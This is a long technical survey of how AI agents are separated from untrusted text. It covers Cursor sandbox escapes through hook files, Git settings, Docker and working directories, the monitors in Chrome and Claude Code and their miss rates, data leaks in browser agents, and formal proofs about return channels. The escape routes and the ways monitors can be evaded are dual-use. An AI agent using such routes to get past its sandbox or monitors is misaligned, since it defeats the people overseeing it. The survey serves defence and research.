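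Cursor's agent normally needed the user's approval to run a command outside the sandbox, but it could write to this file freely. Cursor then ran the hooks outside the sandbox without asking. *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds that the file could arrive with a malicious project, in which case the user would only have to open the project and let the agent complete a turn.

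Cohen recommends treating the file as a set of commands instead of ordinary project data. Cursor should ask for approval before running a hook, and show both the command and the file it came from. A stronger fix would run hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands, so that the agent would gain no power by writing a command into a file instead of requesting it openly. Cursor rated the flaw high severity.

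The Python flaw followed the same pattern. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail*, an agent in Cursor's sandbox on a Mac could replace the project's Python program, and Microsoft's Python extension would then run the replacement with the user's full rights. The extension's behaviour is reasonable when only the user and their colleagues can change the project, but it became dangerous when Cursor added an agent that might be following a stranger's instructions. ConfFuzz found many flaws of this kind in ordinary programs.

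The Git flaw in Pillar's series was the second of its kind in 2026. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) lists the first, published in February, which let Cursor's agent change Git settings that made Git run a program automatically. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5. The later flaw got past rules that recognised Git's files by location, because Git can keep the same kind of settings under other names. For the same reason, Hardy objected to protecting the billing file by name.

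Docker gave agents a more direct way out, because it runs outside the sandbox and accepts requests from other programs. Debian's *CVE-2026-73218* describes this problem in Cursor on a Mac with Docker and a related tool installed. Cursor's sandbox still restricted the agent itself but not Docker, so an agent could use Docker to read and change files in the user's home directory without requesting further permission.

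Another Cursor flaw, not one of Pillar's seven, let the agent change the limits of its own sandbox. *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the sandbox allowed each command to write to its working directory, the folder in which the command runs. But the agent could choose that folder, including one outside the project. Checking the form of the folder's name would not have helped, because the name could be valid. Chromium avoids this problem for downloads by having the browser process choose the folder. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.

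These reports show that the flaws existed, but not how often an attacker could exploit them. In the demonstration, Cohen told the agent directly to create the settings file, which tested the sandbox but not the model's resistance to planted instructions. A model that ignored every instruction in a stranger's code would not write the file in a real attack. But a sandbox is supposed to protect the user when the model fails, so it is fair to test it by assuming the model has failed.

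Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their rating because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a project containing planted instructions. This reasoning is not very reassuring, because programmers routinely download and open projects written by strangers. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google "moved on", and Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either flaw.

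Cohen and colleagues recommend that sandboxes forbid everything by default, that agents get explicit approval before changing files that can trigger commands, and that software check a whole command with its options, not just its name. Asking for more approvals may achieve little by itself, because Anthropic's testers readily approved dangerous commands. A more promising suggestion is to record whether the user, the downloaded project or the agent created each file, so that an editor could refuse to run anything the agent had written. This record would be similar to a CaMeL label. It would have to stay with the file through copying and renaming, and every program that reads the folder would have to respect it.

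### Which systems had a quarantine

None of these systems had a quarantine in Willison's sense, which requires both a reader without tools and a strict limit on what that reader can return.

| System | Did the part that read hostile text lack tools? | What limited its output? | Main missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent frameworks | No, the sub-agents had tools | Nothing | Meaning: whether an error was real |
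| ChatGPT Apps | No, one model read everything and could call every app | Two documented fields, which the software did not enforce | Form and authority: which fields a message could have, and who could set them |
| ORBIT's summaries | Yes | Instructions to the quarantined model | Form: whether the summary contained anything beyond permitted facts |
| Sandboxed coding agents | No, but the sandbox restricted the tools | Which folders the agent could write to | Authority: whether a program should run what the agent had written |

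The attacks therefore do not show that Willison's pattern fails. The multi-agent frameworks divide work by speciality, not by trust, and having several agents does not by itself protect the one that makes decisions. ORBIT came closest to the pattern, and adding opaque references or closed types would make its defence a real quarantine. The Twin Agent results suggest that ORBIT's coding agents would then complete far fewer tasks.

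The coding agents have more in common with browsers, because the operating system confines the agent whatever the model does. In the browser escapes from 2019 to 2026, a confined renderer also got a trusted program to act for it. But browser developers have a reviewed list of the messages a renderer can send, and no such list exists for a project folder. Any program that reads the folder, including one the user installs later, can become the receiving end of a channel. The program's developers may not know that a sandboxed agent can write the files their program runs.

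## How products separate models and check what returns

An agent built into a web browser acts mostly through that browser, so the browser's developers can control nearly everything the agent sees and does there. Google relies on this in Chrome, where its Gemini model can click, type and move between websites for the user. Parker (2025) described the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, shortly before Google released the feature.

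### Chrome's critic

The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, and Parker accepts that this makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. Google therefore added another model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not the page, and approves or rejects the action. When it rejects one, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try something else. If the planner keeps failing, the planner can return control to the user.

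Parker names Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, but Chrome's planner reads untrusted text before almost every click, while Willison's never reads it. Chrome's planner is more like a renderer in that it can only request actions, and a more trusted component decides whether to allow them. The return channel is the metadata that describes each request.

The width of this channel depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker does not list. A few words can describe a click on "Add to cart", but a description of an email might include text the planner drafted after reading a hostile page. Parker claims only that the critic cannot be poisoned "directly from the web".

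If an attacker changed Bob's address in the meeting notes, the critic would see a request to email the budget to someone, which is roughly what the user asked for. The critic could not compare the address with the notes, and letting it read them would expose it to the attacker's text.

### Limits on websites

Site isolation keeps a compromised renderer away from other sites' data. An agent that could visit any site where the user is logged in would undo much of this protection. Chrome's design therefore keeps two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. The browser doesn't show the agent content from any other site, including advertisements embedded in a page the agent is reading. An attacker who takes over the planner can send data only to sites on the second list.

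Ordinary software enforces the lists but doesn't decide what goes on them. When the planner wants to open a new site, a variant of the critic judges whether the site is relevant to the task. A model has to make that judgement because the browser has its own record of which site a renderer is showing, but not of which sites a task requires.

Other checks are simpler. A web address can carry private data out, so fixed software limits the addresses the planner composes to known, public ones. The browser asks the user before the agent opens a site on its list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model never gets direct access to the password. For payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" for the user. A separate classifier checks every page for prompt injection and can block actions that result from it.

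The first version was less strict than the full design because it tracked only the writable list. Google began releasing the agent, called auto browse, in late January 2026. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic and the restriction to relevant sites as parts of auto browse, but did not mention a separate list of readable sites. Companies can also apply their data-protection rules to the agent, so that it cannot export data its user is not allowed to export. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often attacks succeed, though Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach these boundaries.

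### Anthropic's outer limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, concentrates on limiting the damage an agent can do if its model fails. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all but about 0.1% of single attacks in a Gray Swan test, but that 5% to 6% succeeded when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. It therefore sets the outer limits with ordinary software, differently for each product:

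- The Claude website runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers.
- Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files on the user's computer, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default.
- Claude Cowork, for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can see only the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside it.

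Inside these limits, the model with the tools still reads untrusted text. Anthropic warns that checking a tool does not make its results safe, because a connector to GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a hostile file. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies, programs between the agent and its tools that enforce rules about files and network access. The proxies can also have a small model inspect each result before the agent reads it. Anthropic prefers to inspect results immediately because the log of a successful attack may show only an authorised request.

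Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the software adds a warning to a suspicious result before passing it on. A separate classifier then judges the agent's riskier actions. Like Chrome's critic, the classifier does not see the untrusted text. It also does not see the agent's messages, so the agent cannot argue for a dangerous action.

This protection also prevents the classifier from tracing where values came from. In Anthropic's example, the agent uses a job number that the user never mentioned, and the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. It would have the same problem with Bob's address. The classifier also does not review edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them later. Several of Cursor's flaws, however, involved other programs running files from the project folder.

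In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Because there were only 52 real actions, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Neither test measured prompt injection specifically. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic made it the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August 2026.

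When a sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If something looks wrong, the software adds a warning to the result but still delivers it. Anthropic notes that sub-agents could isolate untrusted content by returning "structured facts" instead of raw text. But it warns against trusting a sub-agent's output more than other tool results merely because it came from the company's own system. The frameworks that Triedman and colleagues tested had this weakness of trusting sub-agent output too much.

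### A leak through an approved address

The outer limits have failed too. Cowork's proxy allowed requests to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy checked each request's destination but not whose account it used.

Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts only requests carrying that machine's session token. The check could not run on Anthropic's servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. Anthropic concluded that approving a web address gives the agent every function available through that address, so each function needs the same scrutiny as a tool.

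Hostile instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a hostile prompt into Claude Code, and Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so nothing about their source marked them as suspicious. Willison had already pointed out this weakness in the two-model pattern. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the attack.

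### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta published a simpler rule for deciding when an agent needs such limits. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes its inspiration from Chromium's Rule of 2 and from Willison's lethal trifecta. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

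A developer can satisfy Chromium's rule by switching to a safer programming language, but Meta's rule offers no equivalent. Meta in effect treats every model as unsafe code, and intends its rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta's rule also divides Chromium's "high privilege" into access to data and the ability to act.

An email assistant would normally have all three properties. Meta suggests removing one by accepting mail only from trusted senders, by keeping the assistant away from real data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The task with Bob's document needs all three, since the assistant has to read shared notes, open a private file and send it.

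A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context, so a developer could let one session read web pages and give the tools to another. The channel that returns results from the first session to the second must still be narrow, because a free-text summary would itself be untrusted input.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta's example agents are hypothetical, and the company does not say which of its products follow the rule. It acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, such as when a user approves a warning without reading it.

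### Archestra's multiple-choice questions

Archestra, a small company, has described a channel much closer to Willison's original idea. Its open-source software sits between an agent and the language model it uses. Iskhakov (2025), in *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, compares the design to the board game Guess Who?, in which players identify a hidden character by asking questions.

When the agent fetches a report from GitHub, for example, the software shows it only to a quarantined model. The main agent writes a question with numbered answers, such as whether the report is a bug report, a feature request or something else. The quarantined model replies with a number, and the main agent can ask more questions until it knows what to do. If the main agent needs a name or an identifier, the software keeps that value outside the agent's context until the final response. If the questions don't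 lead to a decision, the software asks the user.

The main agent writes the possible answers before it sees the report, so the report's author cannot add text to them. In Iskhakov's example, the agent asks one question with five possible answers and three yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 ways, which is about 5.3 bits.

This is the vendor's own account. Iskhakov describes a trial against one attack and says that failures are rare in practice, but gives no measurements. When a user called Dieter_be asked whether the protection applied to every request, Archestra's staff replied that customers turn it on for individual tools.

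Archestra has since changed the design. Its current documentation, *Guardrails*, describes a system still in beta that labels each session by how trustworthy its content is and who may see its data, much as FIDES does. Fixed rules then determine which tool calls are allowed. An agent can have a sub-agent read risky content, but the sub-agent must reply in a strict format the agent has requested. If the reply fits the format, the session keeps its trusted label.

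According to Archestra's documentation, injected instructions cannot return this way, but that depends on whether the format may include text. In Archestra's article *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, Chi allows "a short string slot" when the planner has asked for one. Chi also criticises vendors who paste a model's summary into the main agent's context and call it a dual-LLM design. Even without text, a false answer in the right format would keep its trusted label, which SPA would not allow.

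ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a similar split in a product that approves employees' requests for access to company systems. Quarantined agents read the reasons employees give and usually send the deciding agent a choice from a fixed list. Sometimes they send a cleaned summary instead, which has the same weakness as ORBIT's summaries.

### What checks each message

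The products differ in what they pass back and in whether ordinary software or a model checks it.

| Product | What reaches the privileged side | What checks it | Fixed software or a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Metadata about a proposed action | The critic | Model |
| Chrome | A request to open a new site | A variant of the critic, with the browser enforcing its decision | Both |
| Chrome | A web address the planner composed | A test for known, public addresses | Fixed software |
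| Claude Code | The text of a tool result | A classifier that can add a warning | Model |
| Claude Code | A proposed action, without the text that led to it | A list of safe tools, then a classifier | Both |
| Claude Code | A sub-agent's result | A classifier that reviews the sub-agent's actions and can add a warning | Model |
| Claude Cowork | A request to Anthropic's servers | A proxy that checks the session token | Fixed software |
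| Archestra, 2025 | The number of an answer | Archestra's proxy | Fixed software |
| Archestra, 2026 | A reply in a requested format | A policy engine | Fixed rules, though a model labels tools that no rule covers |
| ConductorOne | A choice from a list, or a summary | Code or the quarantined agent | Either |

Fixed software can check a message when it has something definite to compare it with, such as a token or a list of answers. Companies use models to judge whether an action serves the user's purpose, because nobody can list every acceptable action in advance. A model can catch a danger its developers never anticipated, but an attacker can keep trying until the model misses an attack.

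### Seven browsers tested in Washington

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data even when both are open or one is embedded in the other. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined seven products in late January and early February 2026 to test whether browser agents preserve this separation.

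The researchers built harmless test pages about a person named Alice. One page said that Alice liked cats and contained an embedded page from a different site saying that she liked horses. If the agent answered that Alice liked both, it had read across the boundary between the sites. The researchers also asked each agent to type into a page, and then to do whatever a page instructed. If an agent did not do one of these things, they tried at least three times in new conversations.

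| Agent | Read the embedded page from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Obeyed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four agents could both read another site's content and write to a page, the two abilities an attacker would need to steal data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner succeeded in stealing data only on Atlas, using a simplified prompt injection on their own pages. The attack worked whether the hostile page contained the other page or was embedded in it. Their basic attempts on the other three agents failed, but they argue that the boundary between sites is now only as strong as each model's resistance to prompt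 injection.

Chrome's result fits Parker's description of the first version. The full design would hide embedded pages unrelated to the task, but the first version did not track the list of readable sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also question how Chrome decides which sites are relevant and how well that decision withstands hostile input.

Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page, which is an especially broad power. The researchers had turned on a setting that lets it act without asking, but in their demonstration it still asked before following a page's instructions. Both Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

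Firefox was the most restrictive. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox wrote a visible message to the chatbot containing the page's title and text, but nothing from embedded pages. The chatbot could not act on the page, and neither could Edge's agent, though it freely read other open tabs. These restrictions made the agents safer but much less useful.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, and a later University of Washington article reports that Perplexity had also declined. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research.

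Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reported similar problems that January and recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. The security company left the products unnamed because the affected vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure.

### How often data crossed between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often such leaks happen. In the main test, an agent first handles private information on one simulated website, such as a bank. It then visits another, such as a discussion forum, where an attacker has planted text meant to make it reveal that information. A leak counted only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

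They ran each combination of sites three times on Atlas and Comet, which they had to operate by hand. Their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5 and 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are far higher than the single-attempt figures Anthropic reports, but the models and attacks were different. Comet's rate also shows that the simple attempts in the Washington study understated its vulnerability.

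The open-source browser BrowserOS leaked data even without an attacker. When a page embedded a page from another site and the user asked the agent to put a summary of everything in a text box, the agent copied the other site's data every time. Without an attack, it did not leak data when it visited the two sites separately.

Wang and colleagues then added labels like CaMeL's to BrowserOS. The labels follow each piece of data and record which site it came from. If the agent tries to write to a different site, the software stops and asks the user. In their tests, this reduced leaks to zero, slowed the agent by 2% to 6%, and did not measurably reduce the number of tasks it completed.

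But the user can still approve a leak, and many ordinary tasks move data between sites. Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Under this rule, the user would have to approve that transfer too.

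## What can be proved about a channel, and where the browser comparison fails

Labels stopped every leak in the BrowserOS tests, but a test covers only the attacks its designers chose. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks nobody has thought of. But it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and it rules out only the harm it defines.

### Explicit and implicit flows

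Suppose an agent manages a customer's bank account and can send email. If it copies the balance into a message to a stranger, the balance leaks through an explicit flow. The agent could instead send "yes" if the balance is above $10,000 and "no" otherwise. Neither word comes from the account, but the stranger still learns something about the balance. This is an implicit flow, in which a secret determines which message the agent sends, or whether it sends one at all.

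Software can follow explicit flows by giving every copy the label of the original. To follow implicit flows, it also has to label decisions, usually by keeping a label for the program's current position. When the program branches on a secret, that label is set to "secret", and everything the program produces inside the branch gets the same label. FIDES leaves this out because it would block too many actions.

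Noninterference, a standard from 1982, rules out both kinds of flow. It requires that an attacker would see the same thing if the secrets were different. Many useful agents fail this test. For example, an assistant whose job is to answer meeting requests with the user's free hours reveals private information to whoever asks.

### Comparing an agent with a version that ignores injections

In November 2026, Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey proposed a looser standard in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. The standard compares an agent with a reference version that differs only in that its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Both versions follow the same plan, which a trusted planner writes before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the same monitor checks their tool calls. The real agent is relatively secure if injection lets an attacker learn only what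 the reference version would also reveal.

More exactly, for any two values a secret might have, if an attacker can tell them apart by injecting instructions into the real agent, the attacker must also be able to tell them apart in the reference version, though perhaps by sending a different email. In Dongol's meeting assistant example, an injected instruction to send the calendar succeeds, but the agent passes because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. If the agent also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that, the agent fails, because no email would make the reference version reveal the code.

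The idea comes from research on processors that guess what a program will do next and run those instructions early. Researchers wanted to know whether guessing leaks anything that running the program in order would not. For agents, the advantage is that nobody has to list the permitted disclosures for each task, because the plan already determines them.

Relative security is a weaker standard than it may sound. Suppose a plan lets a stranger guess a secret code once and tells them whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole code. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the stranger could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them. Without the injection, though, the run would have revealed only whether one guess was right. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which this agent fails.

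The example of Bob's document shows another weakness. If someone has replaced Bob's address in the meeting notes, a quarantined model that ignores every planted instruction will still return the false address. The reference version would therefore send the budget to the attacker too, so the agent passes because injection has added nothing. Someone would have to check separately how much the plan itself can disclose. Dongol proves that any limit on what the reference version can disclose also holds for a relatively secure agent.

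### Three agents with two models

Dongol applies the standard to several small two-model agents. In the simplest, the plan reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, has the quarantined model write a reply using both, and sends the reply to the attacker. An uncompromised quarantined model would base the reply only on the email, but a hijacked one can quote the notes, and the plan will send them. The notes leak through an explicit flow even though the attacker has added no tool call and the planner has read neither the notes nor the email.

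Adding labels like CaMeL's stops this. The software labels the notes private, along with any answer the quarantined model writes with access to them, and the monitor blocks private values from being sent to the attacker. Dongol proved this agent relatively secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the monitor also blocks the honest reply, because the quarantined model had the notes when it wrote it. The agent is therefore secure partly because it never sends the attacker any message, including the reply it is supposed to send.

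Even this result holds only if the attacker cannot see what the monitor refuses. An error message that shows the contents of a refused email leaks the notes, but one that names only the refused tool is harmless here.

A third agent keeps the labels and the monitor, but its plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Every message passes the label check because the labels track values but not the decisions based on them. A hijacked quarantined model can base its answer on the notes and so leak one bit about them to the attacker. FIDES also permits this kind of implicit flow. CaMeL's strict mode labels decisions too and should close this gap, but Dongol leaves the analysis of that mode for future work.

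Restricting the answer to a closed type would not have prevented this leak, because a yes or no is enough to cause it. Closed types protect the planner from planted instructions, but they don't stop the quarantined model from leaking secrets it has already seen. A better precaution is to avoid giving it the notes. In Dongol's model, an answer can depend only on what the plan passes to the quarantined model, so a quarantined model that receives only the email cannot reveal the notes.

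### What the proofs assume and exclude

Dongol's most general theorem concerns agents without a quarantined model, so the model that reads untrusted text may also request tool calls. Such an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if at the step when it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Withdrawing the tools a step later leaves a gap, even if the agent has not yet read the user's files, because it may still hold private data from an earlier task.

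This theorem treats each injection as a single tool call and assumes that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The rule can also block legitimate tasks, since an agent that has lost its email tool cannot reply to the email it has just read. A monitor that refused everything would be perfectly secure by this standard, so developers still have to measure how many tasks an agent completes.

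All of the theorems rely on seven assumptions about the software that runs the agent, and real products break many of them.

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| A trusted program runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change steps | A model that chooses each step as it goes |
| Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor | A browser that the monitor does not control |
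| Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | Software that adds new emails to the prompt automatically |
| The attacker cannot see refusals | An error message or a public log |
| The attacker cannot see the agent's internal steps | A reply to the user that loads an image from the attacker's server |
| A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | Long-term memory |
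| The attacker cannot write to trusted sources | A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders |

The assumption about sessions failed in practice in 2024, when a researcher showed that a web page could place an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where it affected later conversations. Dongol models this as an agent that gets its tools back at the start of each session, just before it reloads the hostile text from memory. If the monitor treats memory as untrusted and withdraws the tools when the agent loads that memory, the guarantee holds again.

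The framework covers only leaks. If an injection makes an agent delete a folder or pay a false invoice without revealing anything, the agent can still count as relatively secure. Dongol also excludes systems with several agents, errors in the plan, and tools whose answers depend on the agent's query, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The framework doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, such as Chrome's agent and Claude Code, because they have no fixed plan to compare against.

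The theory and its 25 example agents take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and Isabelle checked every one. The examples are deliberately tiny, so the result for the labelled two-model agent is not a proof about CaMeL.

### What the LLMbda calculus adds

In February 2026, Garby and colleagues introduced LLMbda, a calculus for agents. A calculus here is a very small programming language with exact rules, designed so that people can prove things about it. FIDES came with a theorem about one particular agent loop, and CaMeL came with no theorem. Garby and colleagues proved their theorem about the language itself, so it holds for every agent written in LLMbda, including agents that run code a model has just produced.

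In LLMbda, conversations with a model have labels, just as values do:

1. When a program sends a value to the model, the conversation takes on that value's label in addition to its own.
2. The model's reply gets the conversation's label.
3. If the reply is code, the code runs under that label, and so do its results.
4. A program can make a temporary copy of a conversation, clear it, and use it for one question. The main conversation stays as it was.

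The last step gives the programmer a quarantined model, so a program can set up the split between two models when it needs to. The labels still apply if the programmer does it differently.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference that covers both explicit and implicit flows. It is stated in terms of the probabilities of results, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. It covers trust as well as secrecy, so untrusted text cannot influence a value that the language labels as trusted. If a payment tool accepts only trusted recipients, an attacker cannot choose the recipient. This guarantee rules out some of the hijacking that relative security ignores, and it would have stopped the budget from going to the altered address.

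The theorem makes one exception, for runs that do not finish. When a policy check fails, LLMbda stops the program, and a secret may have determined whether the program reached that check. Someone waiting for an email can learn something from its absence. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on how much this exception can affect the results:

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the run fails to finish under two different secrets. Δ measures how much the visible results differ between the secrets. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each result. If the run fails to finish 10% of the time with one secret and never with the other, Δ is at most 0.05. If it always finishes with both, Δ is zero and the results reveal nothing about the secret.

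Leaking one bit when a run stops is often tolerable, but repeated leaks can be serious. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. This is why CaMeL's unlabelled retry loop matters. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the labelled program, and a program cannot catch a failed policy check and continue. But the theorem covers only a single run, so if a user or other software keeps restarting the agent, each restart might leak another bit.

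LLMbda also lets a program endorse a value, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, but it does remove the protection against false data. They describe a safer version that endorses only values from a fixed list of *n*. This should limit an attacker to log₂ *n* bits, though they have not proved it. *Trident* proves a limit of that kind for its bit budgets.

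Garby and colleagues ran their agent three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, without attacks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 36 of the 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Their agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of the gap.

The Lean proofs cover the actual program that runs the agent and calls the model, so there is less room for the software to differ from the theory. However, the tools in the banking test were simulations written in LLMbda, and the calculus does not yet model real outside services. Developers still have to label each source correctly and put the right checks in each tool.

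### Whether a model can guard a boundary

LLMbda's guarantees rely on ordinary software to enforce the labels. Wang, Jha and Lin, who found the attacks on ChatGPT Apps, argue that no fixed rule can do this when the messages are in natural language. They sketch an ideal version of ChatGPT in which each app has a separate conversation. The main model summarises the user's request for the app and inspects the app's reply before adding it to the main conversation. They conclude that even this design would let some attacks through.

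On Android, apps exchange messages with typed fields, and the operating system can check the fields and the sender's permissions against fixed rules. Fixed rules can't distinguish a harmless list of hotels from one with a remark that steers the user's later searches, because the difference is in the meaning. Only another model can judge the meaning, and an attacker can look for wording that misleads that model.

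Wang and colleagues see a deeper problem with inspection. An operating system can pass on a message without reading its contents, but a model has to read a message to judge it, and whatever it reads can affect what it does next, including that judgement. They describe the model as "being programmed" by the messages it inspects.

They support this with a proof by Wolf and colleagues that, for any behaviour a model has some chance of producing, some prompt will bring it out. They also cite experiments by Kim and colleagues in which no known defence reliably kept a model from writing the word "purple". The second example is less discouraging than it looks, because ordinary software could find and delete the word in the model's output.

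The two-model designs suggest a similar reply. Wang and colleagues assume that the messages are free text, but a designer can restrict them. If the quarantined model must pick one of three answers, software can check its choice against the list before any other model reads it. If the planner gets only an opaque reference, the software moves the text without interpreting it, much as Wang and colleagues say an operating system should. Jacob and colleagues note that their typed design becomes complete separation if the quarantined model returns nothing. Each permitted type is therefore a limited and visible exception to that separation.

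Wang and colleagues accept that restricting the format of returned data reduces the risk, but not that it can eliminate it. They have a point, because the planner still reads a typed value after the software has checked it. Dongol proves that filtering untrusted text makes an agent behave exactly like the reference version, provided the model never treats anything that passes the filter as an instruction. A typed interface is one way to meet this condition, but meeting it also depends on the model, since a model that treated every value as an instruction would defeat any filter.

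The condition is at least plausible for a short list, and a developer can try every item on it, which would be impossible with free text. Wang and colleagues' argument therefore applies fully to ORBIT's summaries and Twin Agent's hints, but only weakly to a choice among three suppliers. Their pessimism is more justified for the tasks ChatGPT Apps were built for. In those tasks, a user wants the model to combine whatever several apps have written, and few of them could be done using only numbers and short lists.

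### What the browser record adds

A browser process often has to interpret the messages it receives, so it doesn't fit neatly into Wang and colleagues' comparison, which says that an operating system "ideally" passes messages on without interpreting them. Chromium treats its browser process as a kernel for its renderers, and its older security advice makes that process responsible for all policy, including sizes, file paths, object names and permissions. To apply such a policy, the browser process has to interpret what the renderer sent. Firefox's browser process opened the web address in the dialog message, and Chrome's copied the handle it received.

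Data can also take control of a conventional program. In a use-after-free such as the one in Chrome's file writer, an attacker's data may determine what the browser process does next, which resembles what Wang and colleagues describe in models. But the browser fault lies in a particular piece of code, and a memory-safe language can prevent most faults of that kind. A model's input shapes its next step even when the model is working normally.

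The browser record also weakens the case for closed types. Chrome's messages had types, generated code checked them, and security reviewers read their definitions, yet attackers still escaped the sandbox. Of the five flaws compared earlier, the one in Firefox's dialogs is the only one that a stricter schema would certainly have stopped. Chromium warns that code receiving a message cannot assume that memory positions are valid or that calculations will stay within range.

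A return channel with closed types is nevertheless easier to secure than a browser's channels in one respect. A compromised renderer runs the attacker's own code, so it can send messages in any order and close a connection halfway through a request. A quarantined model returns output only when the software calls it. It has no handles to pass and no connections to close, so the timing and handle flaws have no close equivalent in its output.

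Such flaws could still occur in the controller, which is ordinary software that must track references, labels and sessions. CaMeL's missing labels were errors of this sort. Experience with browsers therefore applies quite directly to the controller, and much less so to the planner.

Agents are less able than browsers to check whether a message is true. A browser process can often ignore a renderer's claim and consult its own records, which show what site the renderer is displaying and whether the user picked a file. An agent usually has no independent record of whether an email asks for a meeting, because the email is the only evidence. *Trident*'s invoice example avoids part of this problem by taking the account number from the company's supplier records. Many tasks have no such records, so the software can limit the possible answers but cannot tell which one is correct.

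### How developers repair flaws

Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's shared conversation needs "an architectural change, not a patch". Browser developers have needed both patches and architectural changes. Google blocked the two Pwnium attacks of March 2012 within 24 hours, but keeping a compromised renderer away from other sites' cookies required site isolation, a major redesign. Developers can patch some flaws in agents as they would a browser's, but others are harder to repair.

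| Where the flaw is | Example | Repair | How a developer can test the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser's receiving code | Firefox opening any address as a dialog | Allow only certain dialogs | Send the same message again |
| A browser's overall design | One renderer having access to every site's cookies | Site isolation | Assume a compromised renderer and test what it can reach |
| An agent's controller | CaMeL losing a label when text is combined | Correct the rule for labels | Test it, or prove it for every program, as in LLMbda |
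| An agent's return channel | A summary that can contain instructions | Use closed types or opaque references | Check every message with software, and measure how many tasks the agent can still complete |
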